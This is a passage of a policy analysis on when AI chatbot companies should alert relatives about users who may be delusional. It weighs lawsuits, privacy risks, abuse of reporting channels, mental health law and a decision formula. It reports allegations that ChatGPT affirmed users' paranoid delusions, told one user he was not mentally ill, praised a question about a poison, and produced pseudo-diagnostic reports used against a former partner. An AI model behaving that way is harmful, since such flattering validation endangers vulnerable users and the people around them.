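If a man believes his mother is spying on him, keeping the company's notice to her vague helps only a little, because he may still wonder why she called that day. Warning him first, as OpenAI does with Trusted Contact, is more honest, but he would then know that the company was about to contact her and might confront her before she had read the message.

### Stein-Erik Soelberg and Suzanne Adams

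A killing in Connecticut shows how serious the consequences can be when a user loses touch with reality. Stein-Erik Soelberg, 56, had worked in the technology industry, and Fox News describes him as a former Yahoo executive. Police said that in early August 2025 he beat and strangled his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, in the Greenwich home they shared, and then killed himself (Fortune, 2025).

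Adams's estate sued OpenAI and its business partner Microsoft in San Francisco that December, alleging that ChatGPT intensified Soelberg's "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at his mother. He believed that she was watching him and that he had a divine mission, the estate claims, according to Particle.news' *OpenAI and Microsoft Sued After Family Says ChatGPT Fueled Delusions in Murder-Suicide*. *Lawsuit claims ChatGPT drove man to murder his mother and kill himself* (Gülen, 2025) reports that ChatGPT allegedly suggested that a blinking printer in the house was tracking him and that his mother was probably conspiring to protect it.

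Soelberg posted videos of long chats in which ChatGPT supported his suspicions and told him that he was not mentally ill, Particle.news reports. The estate says ChatGPT failed to direct him to mental health help. It blames the design of GPT-4o, the model he used, according to Daily Journal's *Estate sues OpenAI, Microsoft over alleged ChatGPT role in killing* (2025). The estate's claims about the cause are allegations, and the videos show only the conversations he chose to publish. Particle.news' *Estate Sues OpenAI and Microsoft, Alleging ChatGPT Fueled Murder-Suicide* says the complaint accuses OpenAI of withholding the complete chat history. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether Soelberg ever told ChatGPT that he meant to hurt his mother.

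Adams was in many ways the natural person to notify, because she was his mother, lived with him, and could have told a doctor how he had changed. But he came to believe that she was plotting against him, and he killed her.

The effect of a notice would have depended on what it said. A message like the one OpenAI sends to a Trusted Contact would have told her that her son might be at risk and asked her to reach out to him. She was 83, and this could have led her into a difficult conversation with a son who thought she was working for his enemies. If she already knew he was unwell, the message would have given her little useful information.

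She might have needed to know that her son's delusions were about her. She could then have stayed with a friend, asked someone else to approach him, or given the police a clearer reason to act. But such a notice would have revealed what he had discussed with the AI, and he might have found it on a shared computer or the kitchen table. She might also have refused to leave her home or to believe that he would hurt her, so we cannot know whether the notice would have saved her life.

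In a case like this, a company could contact a relative who lives elsewhere and doesn't appear in the delusion. That person could ring Adams when her son was out. The company would still need someone to read the conversations closely enough to notice who the son suspected of plotting, and choosing the recipient from a list that puts "mother" first would be dangerous. In the Tumbler Ridge shootings, too, the killer's mother was both the relative at home and one of the victims.

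### What a relative can do next

The mother's first option is to talk to her son. Clinicians try to avoid both arguing with the delusion and going along with it to keep the peace, though most people's instinct is to do one or the other. Aquilina and colleagues describe an approach called non-collusive empathy, which means accepting that the person's fear is real without agreeing that its cause is. Studies of psychiatrists in acute care found that they asked about the belief and how it felt, and questioned its truth only cautiously. Without mentioning microphones, the mother might say that it sounds exhausting to feel watched all night and ask whether he would come and sleep at her house.

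Talking to the person does not always work, and going with them to get help may be more useful than finding a better argument. The man whose delusions followed several days of drug use recalled ignoring everyone's advice, but he went to an emergency department with his partner and a friend.

A relative can also ask to look after things that could kill someone, such as a gun or the car keys. This is one of the few steps that can help even if the person never accepts that he is ill. It is easier if they live together, and it is risky if he thinks his family is disarming him before an attack.

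If he will not see a doctor, his mother can call a crisis team or an early psychosis clinic. In the pathways review, 14 studies described services that accepted direct referrals, and two described systems that required a referral from a family doctor. Going to the right place first may matter. *Hospitalization and help-seeking among first episode psychosis patients* (Yee, Greene and colleagues, 2024) studied 66 patients at a specialist clinic in New Orleans. Those who reached the clinic on their first attempt to get help were less likely to go into hospital afterwards than those who had tried several places. They may have been less ill to begin with, but including a local clinic's number in a notice would cost the company almost nothing.

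Compulsory assessment is the last option, and a relative can usually ask for it but not order it. The professionals who decide will want to know what he has done and how dangerous he seems. A notice without details from the chat gives them little evidence, so most of it would have to come from his mother. Some parents would refuse an admission anyway, as Kenneth Nally's did.

Many relatives have already tried some of this by the time a company would write to them. The Utah mother and Doe had both recognised the delusions before they complained, so they would have learned little from an alert. A treatment team that could see the Utah woman's son quickly would probably have helped her more. Olisaeloka and colleagues recommend involving families in safety planning and teaching them early warning signs such as withdrawal and changes in mood, but this advice assumes a clinician is already involved.

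### When the police come to the door

A frightened relative who lives far away may ask the police for a welfare check, a visit to see whether someone is safe. Police are already often involved when people with psychosis reach treatment. They were the first contact for 20% of patients in an Atlanta study and 12% in a Singapore study, according to the pathways review. In another study, over 45% of patients had contact with the police or an ambulance on the way to care.

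The review classes these as negative pathways and links them to bad experiences for patients and to dropping out of treatment, although they sometimes shorten the delay. Patients who meet the police are often more severely ill already, which may explain some of the difference. The studies also cover arrests and emergencies of every kind, so they don't show what happens when a relative requests a welfare check because of a company's message.

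Such a visit can go wrong in two obvious ways. Officers may find a man who answers politely and seems fine, as the campus police in Berkeley did with Poddar, and leave his family with less chance of persuading anyone else. Or he may treat the officers as part of the plot. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) includes the case of a 35-year-old man who had become attached to a chatbot. When the service changed, he grieved for the chatbot in a delusional way and became aggressive towards his family and the police.

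A crisis team with a nurse or social worker seems a better first call where one exists and nobody is in immediate danger. Companies that want to spare users a police visit should consider that a relative with no other number to call may call the police anyway.

### The missing trial

No published study appears to have measured what happens to users after a chatbot company tells a relative that the user may be delusional. OpenAI's existing notices to adult users' contacts concern self-harm, and the company has not published their results. Olisaeloka and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that researchers still needed to test strategies for preventing AI-associated delusions.

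A trial could start with users who have agreed in advance to let the company notify a chosen contact about possible psychosis. When the software flagged one of them as possibly losing touch with reality and a reviewer agreed, the trial would randomly assign that person to one of three groups. In the first, the chatbot would reply carefully and encourage the user to contact someone. In the second, the company would also notify the chosen contact. In the third, a clinician would ring the contact as well, explain how to talk to the person, help to arrange an assessment and call again over the following weeks. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether the notice is enough without the clinician's help. Anyone who threatened suicide or violence would leave the randomised part of the trial and get the usual emergency response.

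The main outcome could be the share of people who see a mental health professional within four weeks. Researchers should also record compulsory admissions, police contact, injuries to the user or the relative, and whether the two are still speaking six months later. Once users have recovered, researchers could ask them whether they are glad the company told someone, as Stephenson's team asked Jessica. People who turn out to be well need the same follow-up, since they are the ones false alarms would harm.

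The number of users a trial would need looks manageable for a large company. Suppose that 40% of people who are ill would see a professional within four weeks without a notice, and 50% would with one. A trial would need about 385 ill people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If only half of the flagged users were ill, it would need about 770 flagged users in each group.

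Rare, serious harms are much harder to study. If one ill user in a thousand seriously injured a relative, and notices doubled that risk, the trial would need more than 23,000 ill people in each group to detect the increase. It could therefore find that notices help most people and still provide almost no evidence about whether they would endanger someone in Suzanne Adams's position. Researchers would have to investigate each serious injury individually and, from the start, exclude contacts who appear in the user's delusions.

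The results also would not apply directly to people who never agreed to a notice, who may have worse relationships with their families or more reason to distrust the company. An ethics committee would be unlikely to let researchers choose at random which of these people's relatives to notify. If a company introduced such notices in some countries before others, researchers could compare hospital admissions and deaths among its users, much as Edwards compared American states, but the company would have to share its data.

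## How family channels could be misused

A husband who monitors his wife might want a notice because it tells him when she is most vulnerable. He might also send the company a report about her, hoping that it will restrict her account or make the chatbot more skeptical of what she says. Notices and reports need separate safeguards because a notice would give him information about her, while a report would give him influence over how she is treated.

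### Samaritans Radar

On 29 October 2014, Samaritans, a British charity that runs a helpline for people in distress, launched a free Twitter tool called Samaritans Radar. Anyone could sign up, and the software searched the tweets of everyone they followed for phrases such as "I hate myself". When it found one, it emailed the subscriber a link to the tweet with advice on how to help. In its launch announcement, Samaritans (2014) presented the tool as a second chance to notice a friend who was struggling.

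Samaritans Radar did not tell people when it alerted a follower to one of their tweets. Nobody needs permission to follow a public Twitter account, so almost anyone could receive an alert, as HuffPost UK's *Why the Samaritans Were the Worst Possible People to Run Samaritans Radar* pointed out. Responsible Data's *Mental health-related alerts from Twitter* (2016) quotes a former Samaritans volunteer who asked, "What if your stalker was a follower?" Others said they would have to censor what they posted, and over 1,200 people signed a petition against the tool. At first only organisations could opt out. After the protests, Samaritans let individuals opt out too, then suspended Radar on 7 November 2014, nine days after the launch, and closed it permanently in March 2015.

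Some people wanted the alerts, including Ant Meads, who has depression and sometimes used Twitter to call for help. He said he would welcome a system that alerted his friends. The HuffPost writer thought a tool that Meads controlled would have been received very differently. The argument for choosing a contact in advance is much the same.

Samaritans defended Radar, its app that emailed people alerts about other users' tweets, by arguing that the tweets were already public. The Information Commissioner's Office rejected this argument in a letter reproduced in Information Rights and Wrongs' *ICO* (2015). It said that an email from Samaritans "carries a lot of weight" and would change how people read the tweet, and it cited press figures suggesting that only 4% of the alerts were genuine. It concluded that Radar had risked causing distress and probably broke data protection law. A notice from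 a chatbot company would also carry weight, and it would draw on conversations that the relative could not have seen.

The regulator knew of no complaint showing that Radar had harmed anyone. Nine days was too short to find out whether it would, so the episode is better evidence of what people feared than of what abusers do. Samaritans had tested the tool on many people, but most or all of them were connected with the project. A company planning notices to relatives should test them with people who have left violent partners.

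### A partner who insists on being the contact

Abusers seldom need to hack a phone or account because they often have other ways to get in. For a study published in 2018, Diana Freed and her colleagues at Cornell University spoke to 89 survivors of domestic abuse and professionals in New York. They found that many abusers used ordinary features of phones and accounts. Some owned the device or paid for the account, and others forced their partner to hand over a password.

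A husband could pressure his wife into naming him as her trusted contact by standing beside her while she typed in his email address. Under OpenAI's present rules, he would get an alert only if she seemed at serious risk of harming herself, and he would see none of her messages. But he would learn from the alert that she had been confiding in a chatbot, perhaps when he was the cause of her distress. If the company also sent notices about delusions, he could cite one to her friends as evidence that she was losing her mind.

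The best safeguard is to let people choose a contact in private. England and Wales plan to do this for psychiatric patients. Under UK Parliament's *Mental Health Act 2025* (2025), a patient will choose a representative by signing a document in front of a health or care professional or an independent advocate. The witness must state that they have no reason to suspect undue pressure or think the chosen person unsuitable. An app, however, can't detect who else is in the room, and paying a professional to witness every nomination would make the feature expensive and rare.

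A simpler measure would be to let users remove a contact without notifying them. OpenAI currently tells contacts when a user removes them, and a violent husband might see the removal as defiance. Silent removal would protect his wife, but it would also leave well-meaning contacts believing that the company would still warn them. A sister who might have recognised the removal as an early sign of relapse would not learn of it. The company could let users decide during setup whether to announce a later removal, but a husband who made his wife nominate him could dictate that choice too.

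### England's nearest relative

The Mental Health Act 1983 gives many psychiatric patients in England and Wales a "nearest relative", who can object to some compulsory admissions and ask for the patient's discharge. Weatherill, Kingston and Eastwood-Jackson (2026) explain in *Spotlight on upcoming Mental Health Act changes* that the law identifies this person from a fixed list of relationships, regardless of whom the patient would prefer or whether the relative is suitable.

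One woman complained to the European Court of Human Rights that her adoptive father, who she said had sexually abused her, had automatically become her nearest relative. According to Mental Health Law Online's *FC v UK (1999) 37344/97 [1999] ECHR 184*, the role gave him access to information about her treatment and whereabouts, and she had no right to ask for somebody else. In Mental Health Law Online's *JT v UK 26494/95 [2000] ECHR 133*, a patient detained from 1984 to 1996 could not replace her mother as her nearest relative, although she repeatedly alleged that her stepfather had abused her. The government settled both cases by promising to change the law. Patients could not apply to remove a nearest relative until November 2008, more than eight years after the second settlement.

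The 2025 Act replaces the nearest relative with a "nominated person" whom the patient chooses. If a patient hasn't chosen anyone and lacks the capacity to, a mental health professional may appoint someone, taking the patient's past and present wishes into account. A court can remove an unsuitable person and temporarily bar them from the role. Weatherill and colleagues don't expect the change to start before 2028 or 2029. They also warn that some patients who would have had a representative under the old list may end up without one.

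A chatbot company that looked for a user's mother, and then for his brother if it couldn't find her, would repeat the old rule with much less information than a hospital has. For example, a 20-year-old student might have told only a chatbot that he is gay, and his father might have said he would throw out a gay son. If the student then had a psychotic episode, even a notice that said only "please check on your son" might lead the father to search the student's phone.

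The student could protect himself by listing people he doesn't want involved, as the New Zealand form allows. The list would be sensitive, since anyone who opened his account might find his father's name on it. Most people would never write one. A man with a persecutory delusion might list the relative most likely to help him. The company should probably respect his list anyway and look for someone else, because leaving out a good relative may delay help, but telling a violent one can put him in danger at once.

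### An alert in a custody dispute

Relatives could use a notice against a user after the emergency that prompted it has passed. Suppose a company tells a woman's husband that she may be losing touch with reality, and she recovers within a month. A year later they divorce, and his lawyer shows the notice to the judge deciding where their children live. Her parents could use a similar notice to seek guardianship, which would let them make decisions for her. In either case, the judge might mistake the notice for a neutral expert's finding.

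Courts can take a long time to correct a false impression of a parent. In *B.P. v the United Kingdom* (European Court of Human Rights, 2010), a father lost contact with his daughter for five years after his former partner made unfounded allegations of sexual abuse. A mistaken notice from an AI system would usually be a much less serious accusation, but a judge might trust it more because it came from outside the family.

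A company can make its notices less useful to a lawyer by not mentioning the user's delusions. It could write "She may need support tonight, so please ring her" and add that no clinician has assessed her. But a relative who is in danger, as Suzanne Adams was, may need to know what the delusions are about, so the company could include those details only when the recipient is at risk. Even if the notice is vague, a lawyer could still try to obtain the company's own file.

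### The North Carolina suit

In November 2026, James Gates of Charlotte, North Carolina, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped his estranged wife, Cheryl, plan to poison him. His complaint says the chatbot fed her "delusions about her husband spying on her" and planning to leave her and the children with nothing, according to Daily Pioneer's *US man sues OpenAI, says ChatGPT helped his wife plan to kill*. Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* reports that the alleged delusions included a belief that he was abusive.

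Cheryl Gates allegedly asked ChatGPT about oleander, a poisonous plant, and said her husband might feed her the leaves without her noticing. ChatGPT allegedly praised her for asking one of these questions "for exactly the right reason". Her husband had fallen ill in July 2025, and in September he found a handwritten note that listed drugs, some marked "lethal", and included a reminder to log out of ChatGPT.

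Police charged her with attempted murder that October. Prosecutors dropped the charges in April 2026 because investigators had too little preserved physical evidence and too few medical records, and no charges are pending. 99.7 The Fox's *Man Sues OpenAI Alleging ChatGPT Helped Wife Form Plot To Poison Him* (2026) reports that prosecutors could not prove an "overt act". OpenAI says it banned her and gave information to the police.

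Her husband alleges in his complaint that her beliefs were delusions, and no court has ruled on the claim. She may have feared him because he was abusive, or because she was ill. If the complaint is right about the plot, she may instead have invented the fear so that the chatbot would answer. Her question about the leaves would read the same in all three cases. Some beliefs are easier to judge. Fortune reported that ChatGPT allegedly agreed with Adams's son that his mother and a friend of hers had tried to poison him through his car's vents, and a reviewer could reasonably doubt that. A wife's belief that her husband is spying on her, hiding money or hurting her is harder to doubt, because some husbands do these things.

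If a company had taken Cheryl Gates's messages for delusions and written to her closest adult relative, it might well have chosen her husband. Nobody could have known from the conversation whether the notice would warn a man whose wife was planning to kill him or tell an abusive man that his wife was afraid and that the company didn't believe her.

The couple were also in dispute over their children. NTD's *Woman Accused of Using ChatGPT to Research Poisoning Husband* (2025) reports that James Gates applied for custody two days before his wife's arrest. A father who believed his wife was poisoning him would have good reason to apply, so the timing doesn't suggest bad faith. But in a dispute like this, either parent would gain a great deal from a company's opinion about whether the other was deluded.

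### When a relative calls the truth a delusion

An abuser could use a family channel to report his victim as delusional. Suppose a man who hid a tracker in his former wife's car tells the company that she is paranoid, has stopped sleeping and thinks he follows her. A reviewer who opens her conversations would find what he described. Checking a report against the conversations is normally a sensible precaution, but here it would confirm only that she believes he follows her. If the company then made the chatbot more sceptical of what she says, it would be helping him persuade her that she was imagining things.

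If a woman tells a chatbot that her former husband is tracking her, a careful reply would suit her whether or not the tracker exists. The chatbot could ask what she has seen, encourage her to sleep, and suggest a domestic-abuse adviser who knows how to look for trackers, without saying whether her former husband is guilty. Suggesting a search has a drawback for someone who really is deluded, because finding nothing may only convince him that his enemies have hidden the device well.

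She should also be able to find out later what happened. The day before Samaritans suspended Radar, a person asked the charity for the data it held about them. Samaritans said the law did not require it to answer but agreed to do so voluntarily and without a fee, according to Information Rights and Wrongs' *The voluntary data controller* (2014). A chatbot company could keep a record of each report, the reviewer's decision and any change to the account, and show it to the user after a few months so that she could correct it. However, an honest reporter may then face revenge. Leaving out the reporter's name might not protect the sleepless man's mother, since only she knows when his lights are on.

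### When the accuser is the one who is ill

Edelson PC's *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) alleges that a user was delusional and that he used ChatGPT to produce psychological reports describing his former girlfriend, Doe, as unwell. One report gave him an integrity score of 96% and her 26%. Another called her attempts to get him help "weaponized concern". He told OpenAI that one of these reports arose from the worst abuse he had ever suffered in a relationship.

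If OpenAI had offered a form for reporting people who were losing touch with reality, he could have filed one about her. His report might have looked more professional than her own email, with scores, headings and a made-up citation style. Reviewers should give no extra credit for clinical language, since anyone can now produce it quickly. They might learn more by reading the accuser's own conversations. But then worried relatives would have to expose their private chats to report a concern, and some would decide not to.

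The Decoder's *Stalking victim sues OpenAI claiming ChatGPT fueled her ex-partner’s delusions* reports that Doe is also asking the court to stop ChatGPT from producing diagnostic analyses of identifiable people. Such a ban would make this kind of harassment harder. It might also deprive a frightened woman of help understanding her partner's behaviour, unless the chatbot could discuss what he did without diagnosing him.

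### Dissidents as patients

Governments have used the same tactic as the man with the tracker. From the 1960s to the 1980s, Soviet psychiatrists diagnosed some political dissidents with "sluggish schizophrenia", an illness so loosely defined that a person could have it without hallucinations or obvious confusion. Psychiatrists could treat a wish to reform society as a delusion, and a dissident's defense of his views as further evidence of illness. Pyotr Grigorenko, a Soviet general who campaigned for human rights, spent years in psychiatric hospitals. American psychiatrists who examined him after he left the country found no mental illness. The Soviet psychiatric society resigned from the World Psychiatric Association in 1983 while facing expulsion over such cases.

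A chatbot company that looked for delusions would build a list of users who think someone is watching them. In a country where the police follow journalists, some of those users would be right, and the police might want the list. They could also ask a journalist's family to report her. A company can limit the danger by deleting flags that its reviewers reject and by recording what a user wrote instead of a label such as "persecutory delusion". But deleting rejected flags would make it harder to measure how often the software is wrong and to notice a slow change in a user over several weeks.

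### Reports meant to get someone banned

Groups of users on Twitter (now X) have sometimes abused its copyright and spam reporting systems to get accounts they disliked suspended. A man could try the same with a chatbot company by sending five reports about his ex-wife under different names. If she used the chatbot for work, a restriction on her account could cost her money, and if she lost her past conversations, she might also lose a record of what he had done to her.

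The company should not decide a case by the number of reports it receives, and it should let her appeal to a reviewer who took no part in the first decision. But appeals also help dangerous users. OpenAI restored the account of Doe's former boyfriend a day after rejecting his appeal, and her lawyers say the restoration made him more certain that he was right. A company could keep a restriction in place during an appeal, but an innocent woman would then be without her account for longer.

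Penalties might discourage some false reports. A company could ignore further reports from anyone who had knowingly lied, or close that person's own account. But a malicious husband can always claim he thought his wife was ill, and a reporter who is deluded himself really does believe his relative is ill. A warning about penalties would most easily frighten off relatives who are honest but unsure. A mother who doesn't know whether her other son really did bug the flat might decide that writing to the company is too risky. The form should therefore say that honest mistakes carry no penalty.

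### Finding out whether someone uses the service

A stalker may only want to know whether a woman still has an account, or which of three email addresses she now uses. He could report all three and see whether the company's answers differ. The company can prevent this by sending everyone the same reply after the same delay, and limiting how many people one person can report would slow his guessing. The limit would rarely affect an honest relative, but because the reply is always the same, a mother who mistypes her son's address will never learn that her report reached nobody.

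Some people have a good reason to ask for alerts about another user. Doe wanted OpenAI to tell her if the man tried to use ChatGPT again, but the company refused, The Decoder reports. A stalker could request the same alerts by claiming to be the victim, and a support worker might be unable to tell the two requests apart. A judge can check who is asking and hear from both sides, so a company could reasonably insist on a court order. But getting one takes time and usually a lawyer, and many people who are afraid of a former partner have neither.

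## What thresholds would justify telling someone

Even a company with good software and safeguards against abusive relatives needs a rule for when to write to the sleepless man's mother. A rule such as "when he seems to be losing touch with reality" is too vague for a reviewer to apply and leaves out most of what matters.

### Six questions

A reviewer would need to know how serious the possible harm is, how soon it could happen, and how likely the concern is to be right. The reviewer would also need to know whether the user can still decide who should hear about it, what he agreed to earlier, and whether the person receiving the notice is safe.

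Knowing that a user has lost touch with reality doesn't by itself answer any of these questions. Suppose an accountant has believed for three years that a chatbot is conscious and in love with her, and no argument changes her mind. She sleeps well, does her job and sees friends on Saturdays. Even if a psychiatrist confirmed that she had a delusion, nobody could point to a serious harm it was about to cause. She can probably decide who hears about her love life, and she has never named a contact. The company also can't tell from her belief how her husband would take the news. A reviewer who had only her messages couldn't even be sure she had a delusion.

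Moore's team, which studied the chat logs of people in delusional spirals, wants clear rules for escalating a crisis when a user shows tendencies towards self-harm or violence, according to Stanford HAI's *AI's 'Delusional Spirals' (and What to Do About Them)* (2026).

### When the law allows compulsory assessment

Legislators have faced similar questions about detaining people for psychiatric assessment, which restricts a person far more than a message to his mother would.

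California's *Welfare and Institutions Code Section 5150* allows a police officer or an authorised professional to detain someone for up to 72 hours if they have probable cause to believe that, because of a mental health disorder, the person is a danger to others or themselves, or is "gravely disabled". They must not consider only imminent harm.

A person is gravely disabled if they cannot meet their own basic needs for food, clothing, shelter, personal safety or necessary medical care. San Diego County Behavioral Health Services' *Welfare and Institutions Code § 5150 Training and Operations Manual* (2026) says that the county has used this definition since January 2025, and that the inability to meet these needs can also result from a severe substance use disorder. The Los Angeles County Department of Mental Health says the definition expands the old one and took effect there in January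 2026.

Probable cause is a modest standard. The San Diego manual quotes a 1983 ruling that requires "specific and articulable facts" that would give an ordinary careful person at least a strong suspicion. A history of mental illness is not enough by itself. The officer doesn't have to make a diagnosis and may rely on what relatives report, but must evaluate the person face to face or by telehealth and connect the disorder to the danger.

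In England and Wales, section 2 of the *Mental Health Act 1983* allows detention in hospital for assessment for up to 28 days on two conditions. Two doctors must confirm in writing that the person has a mental disorder "of a nature or degree" that warrants such detention, and that the person ought to be detained for their own health or safety or to protect others. Because health alone can satisfy the second condition, someone who is deteriorating but threatens nobody can qualify.

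The UK Parliament has passed a stricter test for detention. Doctors will have to find that, without detention, the patient or another person could suffer "serious harm" to their health or safety, and they will have to weigh how grave and how likely that harm is. The government has given no timetable for this change, according to Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Mental Health Act resources*. Hempsons' *The Mental Health Act 2025* mentions a suggestion that the whole Act could take up to ten years to implement.

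After ten nights of little sleep, the man might already qualify in England on the grounds of his own health. In California he probably wouldn't, as long as he eats, stays in his flat and threatens nobody. That could change if he moved into his car to escape the microphones, because the San Diego manual lists refusing available housing for fear of wiretaps as a possible sign of grave disability.

But according to the manual, a person is not gravely disabled if responsible relatives or friends are willing and able to help him survive safely. If his mother knew, she might keep him out of hospital by letting him stay with her. That is a good reason to tell her, provided he would go.

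### What each threshold leaves out

OpenAI has one threshold for contacting the police and another for alerting a Trusted Contact, and China's Measures set a third. Latham & Watkins presents major property loss as an example of a life-threatening situation, but the full text, which the Japanese law firm City-Yuwa translated in *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), treats it as a separate trigger. A Chinese company must therefore contact someone about major property loss even if nobody's life is in danger.

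| Threshold | Danger that counts | How soon | How sure | Earlier consent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, police | Violence towards others | Imminent | Reviewers find the risk credible | Not needed |
| OpenAI, Trusted Contact | Self-harm | No limit stated | Reviewers think the concern may be serious | Essential |
| China's Measures | Danger to life or health, or major property loss | Present danger; the loss may be past | Clear signs of danger to life | User must name a contact at registration |
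| Therapist's duty, California | Serious violence towards an identifiable person | No fixed limit | Therapist concludes it, or should have | Not needed |
| Section 5150, California | Danger to self or others, or grave disability | Need not be imminent | Probable cause | Not needed |
| Section 2, England and Wales | Risk to own health or safety, or to others | No limit stated | Two doctors agree | Not needed |

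None of these thresholds depends on whether the person can still make the decision. Both detention laws allow professionals to detain an adult who fully understands what they are proposing, because the justification is danger. That makes the laws a poor guide to when to tell relatives about a user who is not in great danger, because that user's own choice should count for more.

None of them requires a check that the recipient is safe, either. This matters less when the recipient is a police officer or a hospital, although a visit from either can go badly. OpenAI and the Chinese regulators rely on the user to name someone suitable. A company that picked a relative itself would have to check that the relative was safe.

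The detention laws can also set a fairly low standard of proof because someone examines the person next. In California, the officer's form is only an application, and hospital staff decide whether to admit the person. A notice to a relative gets no such review. The sleepless man's mother cannot read his conversations to check the company's suspicion, and she will remember it even if the company later withdraws it.

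### A rule for weighing a notice

A simple formula shows how certainty about the user and the safety of the recipient interact. Let *p* be the probability that the concern is right and *q* the probability that the recipient is unsafe. If the concern is right, telling a safe person brings a benefit *B*, and telling an unsafe person causes a harm *H*. If the concern is wrong, the false alarm costs *C*. The company should notify only if:

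*p*[(1 − *q*)*B* − *qH*] > (1 − *p*)*C*

The left side is the expected gain from true alarms, minus the harm from unsafe recipients. The right side is the expected harm from false alarms.

In this example with invented values, the concern is as likely to be right as wrong (*p* = 0.5), telling a safe relative does 10 units of good, telling an unsafe one does 40 units of harm, and a false alarm does 2 units of harm. If there is a 10% chance that the relative is unsafe, the expected net benefit from a correct concern is 0.5 × (9 − 4) = 2.5 and the expected harm from a false alarm is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so telling is worthwhile. If the chance is 20%, the expected net benefit is 0.5 × (8 − 8) = 0, so it isn't. Telling is worthwhile only if the chance is below 16%.

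With the same values for *B*, *H* and *C*, the company needs to be surer about the user as the recipient becomes riskier:

| Chance that the recipient is unsafe | How sure the company must be about the user |
|---|---|
| 0% | More than 17% |
| 10% | More than 29% |
| 15% | More than 44% |
| 19% | More than 80% |
| 20% or more | No certainty is enough |

The last row is the most important because it shows that once *q* reaches *B*/(*B* + *H*), which here is 20%, telling the recipient does at least as much harm as good even when the user is certainly ill. Better detection software would not change this, because being surer about the user does not make a violent husband safer. The first row shows that even the safest mother should not be notified on the basis of a detector whose flags are right 6% of the time, like the weaker one in the earlier illustration, until someone has reviewed the flag.

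The formula understates the harm of some false alarms because it assigns the same small harm to all of them. A man who abuses his wife can do as much damage with a mistaken notice that she is deluded as with a correct one. If a false alarm to an unsafe recipient is also assigned a harm of 40, sending a notice is worthwhile only when the chance that the recipient is unsafe is below about 9%, rather than 16%. A notice with a 10% chance of reaching an unsafe recipient would therefore no longer be justified.

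The formula also includes only the people directly involved. With the original values, a thousand notices, each with a 10% risk of reaching an unsafe recipient, would produce a net gain of 1,500 units. But if a million other users each lost 0.002 units because they became more guarded with the chatbot, the policy as a whole would do more harm than good. Nobody knows whether the real loss per user is larger or smaller than that.

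Rights don't fit easily into the formula either. Even if the expected benefit is positive, a surgeon isn't allowed to operate on an unwilling patient who has the capacity to decide. Someone who thinks users have a similar right over their health information will reject a notice even if it meets the formula's threshold.

The formula can also give absurd results when *B* is very large. If a life is at stake and *B* is 100, it would justify telling a relative who has a 69% chance of being unsafe. This is a mistake because the formula compares telling that relative with doing nothing, when the company could call an ambulance. Nobody has measured *B*, *H* or *q* for real notices, so the formula is more useful for showing which facts a reviewer should look for than for deciding a case.

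### A graded response

A company has several options between saying nothing and calling a relative. Mistakes generally do more harm with each step up, so each step should require stronger evidence.

| Step | Evidence required | Views that would accept it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Make the chatbot's replies more careful | A flag, even one that is probably wrong | All four |
| 2. Ask the user about sleep, safety and how sure he is | Similar signs in more than one conversation | All four |
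| 3. Urge him to contact someone he chooses | Answers or behaviour suggesting that he is getting worse | All four |
| 4. Notify a contact he named earlier | Specific messages that match the terms he agreed to, and no sign that he fears the contact | Chosen contact; telling without consent |
| 5. Ask a clinician or crisis team to reach him | Signs that he cannot keep himself safe, or that serious harm is likely within days | All four if he agrees; otherwise all but silence |
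| 6. Call emergency services | A credible danger to life that cannot wait | All but strict silence |

The listening-only and chosen-contacts views mainly restrict what a company tells relatives and friends, so people who hold them can accept a call to professionals in the last two steps. People who favour silence may also make an exception for a danger to life, but they would then be giving up the view that the company should tell nobody.

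The early steps help supply evidence for the later ones. A user who is asked how he is sleeping may explain that he is writing a thriller, and then the reviewer can stop. He may also describe a plan nobody had suspected. But in an emergency, such as when a user is already on a window ledge, the company should skip steps like asking how sure he is.

From the fourth step on, a reviewer should have to write down the specific messages that justify the decision, much as an officer in California has to state specific facts. An entry like "Wrote on four nights that he had not slept, and today that he has stopped eating because the food is poisoned" would be specific enough for a second reviewer to check and for the user to dispute later, while "Seems paranoid" would not.

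No separate step covers telling a relative whom the user never named, because only the fourth view allows it. It should require at least the evidence for step five, plus some reason to think the relative is safe. By then a crisis team will often be the better choice, since its staff are trained and unlikely to be part of the delusion. A relative is the better choice mainly where no crisis team exists or the team can't come in time.

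American law complicates the fifth step. The emergency exception in the Stored Communications Act covers disclosure to government bodies. A county's own crisis team would probably count as one, but a private clinic would not. If the Act applies to chatbots, a company would need the user's consent before sending the clinic his messages.

### The sleepless man's case

The sleepless man has made no threat and named no contact, and his brother may really have bugged the flat. The company should take the first three steps, which could include suggesting that he stay with someone tonight. If he says he wants to see a doctor, the chatbot can help him find one.

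*B* should include only what telling his mother would add to the milder steps. With the invented values above and only a 10% chance that she was unsafe, the formula would also support telling her if *B* were the full 10 units. If the milder steps would achieve 7 of those units anyway, *B* falls to 3, and the expected result of telling her becomes negative. Her own report could still help. If she wrote that he had stopped going to work and had never talked like this before, a reviewer would have a better reason to keep watching and to suggest a crisis team to him.

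If he adds that he is going to his brother's flat tonight with a knife, the company should call the police at once. This would meet OpenAI's published threshold for police referrals. The reviewer need not decide whether he is deluded, because the knife is just as dangerous if his brother really did plant a bug. His mother might be able to warn the brother, but the police can do that too.

A user's earlier instructions can justify telling someone even without a threat. Suppose that two years ago he named an old friend to contact and listed his warning signs as three nights without sleep and talk of hidden microphones. If those signs appear, the company should write to the friend. It only has to check that the signs are present, and a false alarm would do less harm than usual because he asked for the message. OpenAI's Trusted Contact does not yet offer this option.

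If he believed that his mother, rather than his brother, had planted the microphones, a notice to her might have a 30% chance of ending badly instead of 10%. With the invented values, no degree of certainty about his illness would then justify sending it. The company can still read what she sends, since that tells her nothing. If he gets worse, it should look for a clinician or a named contact who isn't part of the delusion. If he threatens her, she needs a warning as a possible victim, preferably from police officers who can help her leave before he learns that she knows.

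### Who should decide

About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the Tumbler Ridge killer's posts, according to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026). Adding more reviewers might not have changed the decision, but O'Leary accepted in a letter that a different rule would have. It may therefore matter more who writes the threshold than who applies it.

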